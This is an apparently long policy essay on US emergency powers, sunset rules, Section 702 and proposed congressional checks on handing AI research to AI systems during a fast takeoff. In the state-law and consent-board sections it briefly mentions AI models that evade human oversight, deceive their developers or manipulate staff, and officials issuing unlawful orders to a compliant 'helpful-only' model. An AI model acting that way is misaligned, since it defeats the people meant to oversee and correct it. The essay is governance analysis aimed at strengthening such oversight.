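In the 1970s, Congress tried to bring the president's emergency powers under one set of rules. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025), the effort began when President Nixon threatened to pay for military operations in Cambodia under a forgotten Civil War law. A Senate committee searched federal law and found more than 470 emergency powers. Becky Little writes on the History Channel's website that four old emergencies were still in force, including the one President Roosevelt had declared for the banks in 1933.

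The Foundation for American Innovation's *Never Ending Emergencies* (2023) compares emergency powers to tools in a vault. Before 1976 the vault was open. The National Emergencies Act locked it, and the president could open it only by publicly declaring an emergency and naming the powers he meant to use. The declaration would expire after a year unless he renewed it. Congress could end an emergency at any time by a majority vote of both chambers, without his signature.

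The Supreme Court took away that last protection in 1983. *INS v. Chadha* began when the House overruled officials who had let a man stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can undo an executive decision only by passing a measure and sending it to the president, who can veto it. The ruling raised the vote needed to end an emergency against the president's wishes from a simple majority to two-thirds of both chambers, as Dayton (2023) explains in his *Testimony* to a House subcommittee.

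In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border and used it to build more of the border wall. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Under the National Emergencies Act as Congress first wrote it, the Senate's vote would have ended the emergency. Dayton knew of only one emergency that Congress had ended, the one for COVID-19, and that resolution needed President Biden's signature, which he gave in April 2023, three years after the emergency began.

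The Preamble counted 48 national emergencies in force in August 2025. A year later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced another, to protect the electricity grid. The oldest still in force dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Another emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), but presidents have kept renewing it since.

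Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that Trump renewed the emergency declared after the 2001 attacks in September 2026. It quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, who wrote that nobody had decided to make a September 2001 sanctions order permanent, and that renewal continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable". The Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue, but Dayton found that neither chamber had voted on ending one before 2019.

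The Act also sets almost no conditions for declaring an emergency. No law defines one, as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* points out. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 powers that a president can use just by declaring an emergency. On his first day back in office, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country was producing too little energy, even though his administration was trying to block wind power. He renewed it a year later without further explanation.

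That declaration unlocked a waiver in the Defense Production Act, which removes limits on the president's power to direct investment in domestic industry. A president using the waiver on AI companies might therefore not have to show anything about AI. Courts often treat the existence of an emergency as a question for the president. In the case over the president's emergency tariffs, an appeals judge asked a government lawyer how limits can be limits if they aren't reviewable, according to The Preamble. Courts can still rule that a president has gone beyond what a law allows, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it struck down those tariffs.

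The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The *Chadha* ruling would then matter much less, because the president would have no reason to veto a resolution extending the emergency. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

### Two laws on the use of force

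The War Powers Resolution of 1973 already sets the default that the reformers want. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorization must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days if the forces need it to leave safely.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on the 2011 air war in Libya ended on 20 May, but the Obama administration continued to take part, arguing that its role did not count as "hostilities". Congress neither approved the campaign nor cut off its funding. The time limit was definite, but the executive could decide for itself what counted as hostilities.

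The 2001 authorization of force has no end date. Congress narrowed the text before passing it, but presidents still stretched it to cover "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase it does not contain. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on it to fight the Islamic State, which by then had broken with al-Qaeda. An end date would at least have made each president ask Congress to authorize the wider war.

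### What happened to Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has an end date, and only Congress can extend it. The law lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages.

On 29 April 2026 the House voted 235–191 to renew the law until 2029, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. The House added monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. But it had attached the renewal to a bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, and on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill. The House then failed to pass a short extension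 as members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Democrats refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, the day the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* warned that agencies would now find it harder to track a catastrophic attack. In practice little changed, because a secret court had approved collection in March for another year, until March 2027. Jay Clayton, who had since become director of national intelligence, later testified that collection had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate.

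IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the court's March ruling also criticised the agencies because staff had used filters to reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires. The government had until 13 September to release the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. In late October two Democratic senators complained that the ruling was still secret, and suggested that the administration hoped to win a renewal before releasing it. An official fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 percent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the filter searches were left out of both the audits and the annual count because nobody logged them as searches.

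The sunset gave Congress more influence than it has over national emergencies. Agencies sought renewal of the law and did not get it, and the House version had stricter rules. Members had less success debating surveillance on its merits. Trump tied renewal to his elections bill, and Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said in the autumn that the law could pass that year only as part of something larger. More than two dozen groups objected that this approach would avoid an open vote on reforms, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

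### Britain's seven-day rule

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing laws might be too slow or too weak. Ministers have to put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is on a long break when the regulations are made, it has to return within five days. Parliament can also amend the regulations. Even approved regulations end after 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones.

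A similar rule would have brought Congress back in the first week of the August case. If Congress then could not agree, the President's power would have ended instead of continuing.

The government imposed England's first COVID-19 lockdown under the 1984 public health law, which allowed a much later vote than the 2004 Act. Strict limits on one power do little good if officials can use another with looser limits. Even a careful American law on AI emergencies would exist alongside the Defense Production Act, export controls and the National Emergencies Act. Unless Congress stated that the new law replaced those powers in AI emergencies, a president could use them to avoid its limits, as British ministers avoided those of the 2004 Act.

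### Finding a trigger for AI

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The speech changed no law, since only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had been in committee since September, and he plans to bring it back in January.

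A presidential declaration would have legal force, but it might not help much. It would give the president about 150 powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, including one to waive laws on dumping garbage at sea and another to ban exports of farm goods. The president might find one to use against an AI company, as officials did with export rules in June, but Congress would not have debated that use.

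A law meant for a fast takeoff would need its own trigger. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that anyone can define emergencies precisely in advance, since people recognise them only when they see them. AI may be a partial exception because its progress leaves measurable signs. Chan and colleagues suggest watching the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of progress, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They leave a precise definition of the start of an intelligence explosion to future work. The companies hold most of the data, so a trigger would depend on duties to report it.

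### A draft law and three tests

The table outlines a law that Congress could debate now. The thresholds are only illustrative.

| Part | Draft provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | AI systems do at least half of a developer's research with only high-level human supervision, and the developer's progress is at least three times as fast as before AI contributed much |
| Who makes the finding | An independent examiner with staff inside each leading developer |
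| Power | The Commerce Secretary may order the developer to stop using AI systems to build their successors |
| Limits | The order must cover every developer that meets the trigger, including a government project, and cannot affect products already on sale |
| Reporting | The examiner sends the evidence within 48 hours to a committee led by the party that does not hold the presidency |
| Sunset | The order lapses after 14 days unless both chambers approve it, and leaders must recall members and hold the vote |

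The power resembles a suggestion by Chan and colleagues to develop ways of pausing particular AI research workloads in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favourite, which the first limit is meant to prevent. On the most recent figures, 26 percent and 1.9 times, Anthropic would meet neither part of the trigger.

**A false alarm.** Suppose the examiner's measurements were about as uncertain as METR's estimate for Anthropic, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If a developer's true pace was twice the old one, about one measurement in 200 would wrongly show at least three times the old pace. If the true pace was 2.5 times the old one, about one in eight would. Five developers at that pace, each measured four times a year, would produce two or three false alarms a year, although the trigger's other condition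 would rule some of them out.

Each alarm could stop a developer's automated research for up to two weeks. Under the draft, the order would lapse unless Congress approved it, which would limit the damage. But a two-week stop would use up a third of the government project's lead in the August case if the rival kept going. After repeated false alarms, members of Congress might also start to ignore the examiner, or approve every order without reading the evidence.

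On Chan and colleagues' central figures, the pace of progress would reach three times today's a little under thirteen months after AI systems took over all the research. If the examiner began an 11-week study like METR's that day, the pace would be about five times today's when the study finished. The developer would have made more than eight months' worth of progress at today's rate during the study, and the pace would reach ten times today's less than two months after it ended.

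An examiner who already had staff and data inside the company could work faster. Congress could also lower the threshold to two, but then a developer whose true pace was 1.9 would cross it in more than a third of measurements. No threshold avoids both errors, so legislators would have to decide which was worse. Congress could debate that choice properly in advance, because it depends on values and does not require knowing when a takeoff will start.

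The other half of the trigger would be easier to evade. A developer could have a person approve each step of the research without examining it, then report that people had closely supervised the work. The filter searches under Section 702 show that when the people a rule restrains also decide what counts, the numbers can look good while the rule fails. Staff at a secret government project could evade the rule the same way, with fewer outsiders to notice, so the draft puts the examiner inside the project and requires the evidence to be sent to the opposition.

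Suppose the examiner makes the finding, but the President refuses to order a halt because he believes the rival is only six weeks behind. The draft gives his Commerce Secretary the power to halt the research but does not require anyone to use it. Congress would still learn of the finding within 48 hours, because the examiner reports whether or not the President acts. But Congress would have to pass a new law to stop the research, and the President could veto it.

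A better draft would make the halt take effect automatically when the examiner made the finding. The President could lift it only with a signed waiver that lapsed after 14 days unless both chambers approved, and a veto would not help him extend it. In the August case he could still sign the waiver on the first day, and at ten times today's pace those two weeks would bring 20 weeks' worth of progress. But if Congress refused, staff would be taking back research that AI systems had run for two weeks instead of five.

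The President could still attack the finding by replacing the examiner, or by disputing or classifying the measurements. Ackerman thought that legal definitions could not restrain a president without other institutions to enforce them, because "lawyers are cheap" and some will always find a reading that suits him. Letting the opposition-led committee force the same vote by itself would partly address this, provided it had received the evidence and the examiner had gone silent or lost the job.

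Any such law would need a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his emergency powers. Trump might accept limits in exchange for a clear power to halt a company's research, since officials had to rely on a doubtful reading of export law in June. Democrats who made that trade in 2027 would be giving the power to Trump first, so they would have good reason to draft the limits carefully.

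## Standing rules that bind officials without a new decision

The draft law on automated research would do nothing until an examiner found that its trigger had occurred, and a president who disliked the finding could attack it. Pre-authorization gives officials a power they can use once a condition holds. A standing rule needs no such finding because it requires or forbids something at all times, whether or not anyone has declared an emergency. The Posse Comitatus Act, for example, forbids using regular military forces for domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, so a president who wants soldiers to make arrests has to find an exception or ask Congress for one.

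Standing rules suit a fast takeoff because they apply without anyone having to convene. Suppose Congress had already forbidden the project to hand its research to AI systems unless both chambers voted to allow it. In the August case, the President would then have to wait for members to return from recess and approve the handoff, and he could not use his veto to lift the ban.

Standing rules are rigid because they bind officials without a new decision. Locke defended prerogative partly because nobody can write laws for every accident. Legislators who wrote a rule in 2027 could not know how close a rival would be when the rule had to be applied. Officials who believe a rule will lead to disaster will look for a way around it. A rule therefore has to be hard for officials to suspend or reinterpret, and it needs someone who would notice a breach within days and could stop it.

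The table applies those tests to four kinds of rule, supposing that the government runs the leading project. The answers are judgements.

| Rule | Who would notice a breach within days? | Who could stop it? | Could officials get around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project must report how it uses AI | Its own staff, but few outsiders | Nobody directly | Easily, by classifying the facts or claiming an exemption |
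| Several people must consent to a dangerous step | Anyone whose consent officials skipped | The same people, if staff obeyed them | By replacing them |
| Government AI must refuse unlawful orders | Perhaps nobody outside the project | The system, by refusing | By retraining it or changing the official reading of the law |
| Others may act if officials do not | Whoever is waiting for the deadline | Usually a court | Less easily, though they can stall until the deadline |

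### Reporting what happens inside a developer

Reporting rules are the furthest along. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The plan must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks.

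New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and authorizes a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, the 12 days between these deadlines would bring as much progress as four months at today's pace.

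*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper (2026), examines these two state laws, the EU's AI Act and the federal bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, and finds that it is often unclear whether they cover a system that never leaves the company. Both state laws require a developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would prohibit developers from releasing a model without complying, but this would not affect a company that only uses the model internally. EU law probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it requires the detailed report on a model only when the company places that model on the market.

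Reporting rules can also miss gradual changes. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, through more training and new connections to other tools. By March it may be very different, but no single change was large enough to report, and the company decides what counts as large. Regulators also have few ways to check what they receive. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data. The federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, though the register will not show what systems they run.

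Stix and colleagues are a little more optimistic about the wording. They reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could mean more than public release in most of them. But a broad reading helps only if regulators adopt it and courts accept it, and a company with something to keep secret would argue for the narrow reading.

If a company handed its research to AI systems the day after it sent California its summary, the state might hear nothing more until the next summary, three months later. The handover would not be a "critical safety incident" under the law, which covers harm, certain losses of control and models that deceive their developers. Even the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted. It caused no known injuries, so it would probably have had to qualify as deception, and the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke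 it.

Legislators might not see the summaries of internal risk anyway. The California Legislature told the emergency office to limit them to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, but that provision does not mention the summaries. This secrecy protects companies from spies and competitors, but it also means that a reporting law could work as written without anyone in the Legislature learning that AI systems had taken over a company's research.

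The state laws would be nearly useless for a government project. California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as does the amended New York text published by the New York State Senate. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Defense Production Act lets a president make companies accept contracts, the president might be able to override the California duties by writing a secrecy requirement into one.

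Only Congress could write a reporting rule for such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that reports be due every quarter or so, whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities, and each time effective compute grows by a set amount. In 2025, the leading companies' own policies called for new tests after effective compute had grown by a factor of between two and six. A schedule tied to compute suits a takeoff because it speeds up with the research, so if effective compute grew ten times as fast, the reports would arrive ten times as often. The reports she proposes would stay within the project and the executive branch, so Congress would have to add its own committees as recipients.

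### Requiring several people to consent

Requiring a report leaves the decision with whoever already holds it, while requiring consent divides the decision so that no one person can lawfully take the step. Hastings-Woodhouse designed her government project to be easy to stop and hard to move forward.

Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have to justify the halt to the project's audit and risk teams within an hour, and to the board and a senior executive official a few hours later. The board would have the final say on whether training resumed. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker stop the production line. Someone could sabotage the project by pretending to be worried about safety,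 but requiring senior approval for a pause of more than an hour would limit the damage.

Going ahead would take many more people. At each of several checkpoints, the technical teams would have to show the board evidence that the next step was safe, and the board would have to approve that step by a supermajority. One checkpoint comes before the project uses a model internally to speed up research, so the August decision would go to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse's closest model for appointing its members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. If Congress copied that arrangement and set the supermajority at two-thirds, a full board would need four votes to approve a step, including at least one from outside its largest party.

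She would also separate the analysts who track a rival's progress from the people building the system, so that the builders could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. In the August case, this separation might be as valuable as the vote itself, because every board member would rely on the same estimate of the rival.

Board members would quickly notice if officials skipped the vote, because the project could hardly hide a new generation of systems from people with full access to its data centres. They would find it harder to stop the project. The President might dismiss members who voted no, and presidents have long disputed whether Congress can protect such officials from dismissal. Congress could discourage this by requiring four votes for approval however many seats were filled, so that firing members would make approval harder to get. But the President could also ignore the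 board and order the staff to proceed, and the outcome would then depend on whether the staff obeyed.

A physical lock would depend less on officials' obedience than a written rule does, and lawyers would find it harder to reinterpret. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that would run only with a licence, or would not perform particular operations. She proposes them for verifying treaties, but similar chips could in principle block a large training run until several people had entered their approval. Nobody has built such a system at scale, and she cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work.

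Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, though she admits that the line between safety and strategy is blurred. A member who voted on the handover would in practice be deciding how much risk the country should take to stay ahead of a rival, and Dahl thought experts had no special claim to decide that. Congress could leave most checkpoints to the board and reserve the handover decision for itself.

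### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems did most of the project's work, few staff would be left to disobey an illegal order. In response, Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has argued with co-authors for "law-following AI", government systems designed to obey the law even when an official orders otherwise. Such a system would refuse the order immediately, as a soldier or civil servant can, before any court or committee could have heard of it.

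O'Keefe (2026) has since described the limits of this idea in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Law always has gaps, he writes, and "clever AIs will be good at finding them". Using a loophole is legal by definition, so a law-following system could do it. He imagines a system that combines the government's lawfully collected data, from mortgage applications to security camera footage, to identify possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. A malicious administration could use it to scrutinize its opponents and ignore its allies. Each case might look lawful by itself, and defendants rarely succeed in arguing that prosecutors singled them out.

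In the August case, a law-following system would do as the President asked, because no federal law forbids letting AI systems design their successors. If Congress had required the board's approval, the same system should refuse to start until the board had voted. Law-following AI would therefore mainly enforce other rules, and it would add little where legislators had not written any.

Someone would also have to decide what the law meant. If the system accepted the administration's reading, officials could get around a rule with a legal opinion, like the one concluding that American bombing in Libya did not amount to "hostilities". If it relied on its own reading, it would be overruling an elected president on a disputed point of law, which many people would also find undemocratic. As a compromise, the system might refuse an order when courts had already settled that it was illegal, and report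 doubtful orders to Congress.

Outsiders would find it hard to know whether the refusals still worked. AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, as Kwon and Casper note, because a version that complies with every request is more useful for research. A government project would probably keep one too. An official could give that version an unlawful order, and perhaps only the few people with access to the logs would know.

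Because the law has gaps, O'Keefe now wants Congress to approve particular systems as well. Congress would list the government functions most open to abuse, such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home, and ban advanced AI from them by default. To get an exception, an administration would submit a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could use it. Congress would amend the proposal and vote on it as ordinary legislation. Members could ask about a system's general character, as senators do with a nominee, instead of defining good character in law. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

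O'Keefe's rule would reverse the usual effect of a deadlock. The safety bills of September 2026 died without a vote and AI development went on, but under his rule, if a bill got no vote, the system would stay switched off. He accepts that Congress is gridlocked and short of expertise, and he wants it to have its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority.

As written, though, the proposal would probably not cover the August decision. O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without asking Congress, so that they have something to propose, and a system designing its successor looks a lot like development. Congress would have to put automated AI research on the list by name. Approvals would also lag. Even if each one took no longer than an emergency statute, by the time members voted the newest system would be ahead of the approved one by what would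 take months at today's pace. That seems tolerable for prosecutions, where an older system would do, but much less so for a general who thought the enemy was using a newer one.

### When the executive does not enforce

Federal criminal penalties depend on prosecutors who answer to the president, at least until the next administration. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws should keep working when the officials responsible for them do nothing, just as a well-designed aircraft can still land after an engine fails.

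One of the essay's examples is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would protect workers who report AI-related dangers or violations they reasonably believe exist, even if nobody has yet broken a law. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. An unfriendly department could delay a case for about six months, but not indefinitely. It could also rush a poor decision, though it would then have to defend that decision in public.

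At ten times today's pace, those 180 days would bring almost five years' worth of progress. The bill's deadline suits an employment dispute, but in a takeoff it would have to be a few days. California's SB 53 is quicker for some workers. Under it, an employee responsible for managing serious AI risks can ask a state court for a temporary order against retaliation, and an appeal does not suspend the order. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper.

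SB 53 is weaker on penalties. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and they cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company with revenue above $500 million. But the law could let California act when federal officials do not. The state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company that chose to follow the federal rule and then broke it would also be violating California law, so the state could sue. California would lose this power if Congress overrode the state laws, as some members want.

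Courts can act fairly fast when someone can sue. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon over being designated a supply chain risk. But a secret government project might have no plaintiff, so Congress could use funding as a check instead. The Antideficiency Act prohibits federal employees from spending funds that Congress has not appropriated. Congress could fund the project on condition that the board certified every two weeks that it had approved each major step. If the board missed a certification, spending on salaries and electricity would become unlawful without a new vote, and each employee who kept paying the bills would be taking a personal risk. This check would be weakest against a project that needed little money, and it would require a later administration willing to prosecute.

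Backstops also need people who can tell whether a report is true. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995. Asterisk's essay recommends restoring something similar and giving state attorneys general access to federal technical staff. It also acknowledges that spreading authority would slow down an administration whether its policy was good or bad.

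### Rules for systems that nobody has built

Rules written today may not fit the AI systems developed during a takeoff. SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough measure of a model's capability. If progress came mainly from better software, a dangerous model might need fewer operations and fall outside the law. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but yearly reviews would be too slow for a fast takeoff, and the Legislature would still have to act on the recommendations. New York's office can write new rules itself, which is quicker but gives officials more discretion.

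A rule that describes a technology goes out of date with the technology, but a rule about who has to agree before AI systems take over a task depends little on how the systems work. Kwon and Casper describe a similar choice. Regulators could apply duties according to what a system does, such as whether a company relies on it for important work. That test would fit almost any future system, but regulators would have to trust the company's account. Or they could apply duties once the total computing power a company uses to run a system internally passes a threshold, which is easier to check but may miss dangerous systems. A law could use both tests and apply whenever a system met either one.

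Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project's research. She reasons that if research ran 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. Because the limit would depend on how much work people could check, it should continue to make sense whatever the systems are like.

A rule's poor fit also matters less when legislators can correct it. An overly strict rule is easier to correct than an overly lax one, because Congress can loosen a rule at a president's request much faster than it can impose one over his veto. If a ban on handing over research turned out to be a mistake, a president could ask Congress to lift it, but Congress would probably be too late to impose a ban that was missing. This is a good reason to start with strict rules for the few steps that would be hard to reverse.

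Presidents have little reason to sign a law that binds them. Congress might have a better chance with one that took effect in January 2029, because neither party knows who will be president then, but it would leave the next two years uncovered. A frightened Congress might also lift a ban without much thought, and even a short wait would give up part of the lead in the August case. But with a ban in place, the President would have had to give his reasons and win a vote before the handover began.

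## Faster deliberation or slower AI development

A ban on handing research to AI systems would have required the President to win a vote first, and votes take time. Faster deliberation or slower AI development would reduce how far AI advances in the meantime. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, it would make twenty years' worth of progress while Congress spent two years on a bill, but twenty months' worth if Congress passed the bill in two months. If a law instead held AI to twice today's pace, Congress could take the full two years and AI would make four years' worth of progress.

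Legislators would have to speed up their deliberation again for every new decision, whereas slowing AI development would give them more time for all of these decisions. But a slowdown also delays AI's benefits and may let a rival catch up, and somebody first has to decide on it.

### Small committees

Congress once gave a small committee unusual access to information about a dangerous technology. After the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and at most five of each nine from the same party. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members did not have to know what to ask for. The committee could also send bills to both chambers, which joint committees usually cannot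 do.

This access gave a few legislators a say in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, as almost none had had in 1945. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. In October the Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, knew about the dispute and pressed Truman to go ahead. Truman did so on 31 January 1950, about four months after his announcement. Congress as a whole did not debate the decision, and the public heard about the weapon partly because another committee member, Senator Edwin Johnson, let it slip on television. McMahon wanted to go faster than the scientists did, so informed legislators are not always the cautious ones.

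The committee later championed the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee could also come to favour the industry it oversees, especially if its members came from states with many data centres or enjoyed knowing secrets. Limiting how long members serve would help, but the committee would lose some expertise.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, goes further by letting a 48-member Joint Committee exercise the powers of both chambers of parliament if an armed attack on Germany has begun or is imminent and the Bundestag, the elected chamber, cannot meet in time. The committee must first find, by two-thirds of the votes cast, that the Bundestag cannot meet. Two-thirds of its members come from the Bundestag and one-third from the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The committee can pass laws but cannot amend the constitution, and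 the Bundestag can later repeal those laws with the Bundesrat's consent. Ministers may not sit on the committee, and the government must tell it in advance about its plans for such an emergency. Germany added these rules in 1968 and has never used them.

A committee like this could have voted on the handover within days. But a summer recess would not meet the German test, because members can travel. The United States would also need a constitutional amendment to create such a committee, because under *Chadha* a committee cannot make binding decisions for Congress. An American committee could still have a legal right to all the facts and, under each chamber's rules, a right to force a vote.

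Several senators asked for an AI committee in 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ruben Gallego made the request on 9 September and Ben Ray Luján on 24 September. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", and he wanted the new committee to coordinate the existing ones without replacing them. He did not specify its members or its exact jurisdiction.

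In November John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to support a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that one of them, Chris Van Hollen, favoured a joint committee. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to see the details. Their reluctance is unsurprising, since committee chairs would lose some influence.

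In late 2026 the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* linked the idea directly to the danger of automated AI research. A joint committee would at least save the project's staff from briefing each chamber separately. But a committee that could only hold hearings and write recommendations might achieve little. Earlier working groups on AI produced only basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The right to force a vote would matter most in a takeoff, but none of these reports mentions it.

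A commission would be slower still. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan one with members from government and the private sector. She cites as a precedent the 9/11 Commission, which took about twenty months to report. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds would set up a commission on AI and the economy, with 45 days to choose its members, seven months for a first report and thirteen for legislative recommendations, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. If Congress passed such a bill in January 2027, the recommendations would arrive in February 2028. The latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Baird proposes taking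 some steps without waiting for the commission, such as putting independent reviewers inside the companies.

The hardest objection to small committees is that secrecy would keep members from telling their colleagues why they opposed the handover. Senate rules already let the Intelligence Committee publish classified information over a president's objection, but only if the full Senate votes to allow it. A simpler rule would let an AI committee publish its vote without the evidence. An announcement that ten of its eighteen members opposed a step in the project would reveal little to a rival, but reporters and other legislators would know to ask questions.

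### Citizens' panels

A panel of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to reflect the population, is harder for interest groups to control than a committee because its members serve briefly and do not run for re-election. The panel's members hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups and write recommendations. The table gives the approximate length of five panels and how much progress AI would make during each at ten times today's pace.

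| Panel | Members | Time in session | First meeting to result | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's reviews of ballot measures | 20 to 24 | Four or five days | Under a week | Up to ten weeks |
| America in One Room, 2019 | Just over 500 | A long weekend | Four days | Six weeks |
| Belgium's panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | Two months | Twenty months |
| Ireland's assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 and a chair | Five weekends | Five months | Four years |
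| France's climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 | Seven weekends | Eight or nine months | Seven years |

The Irish and French panels took months mainly because members had jobs and met only on weekends. Seven weekends add up to about two weeks of meetings, so a panel that met every day, as many trial juries do, could finish in that time. These figures leave out recruitment, which can take months, but a government could avoid that delay by choosing members in advance. The German-speaking community in Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens since 2019, which picks topics for larger temporary assemblies.

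Secret information is a bigger problem for citizens than for legislators, because members of Congress get access through their office while a citizen would probably need a background check. A citizens' panel could avoid this by discussing beforehand questions of values that require no classified facts, such as how much risk of losing control of AI the country should accept to keep a six-week lead over a rival. Officials could still ignore the panel's answer. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the citizens' climate convention's proposals unfiltered, then dropped or weakened many of them.

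### AI tools for deliberation

AI might make it possible to consult many more people in the same time. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, mostly in groups of about five, considering subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage.

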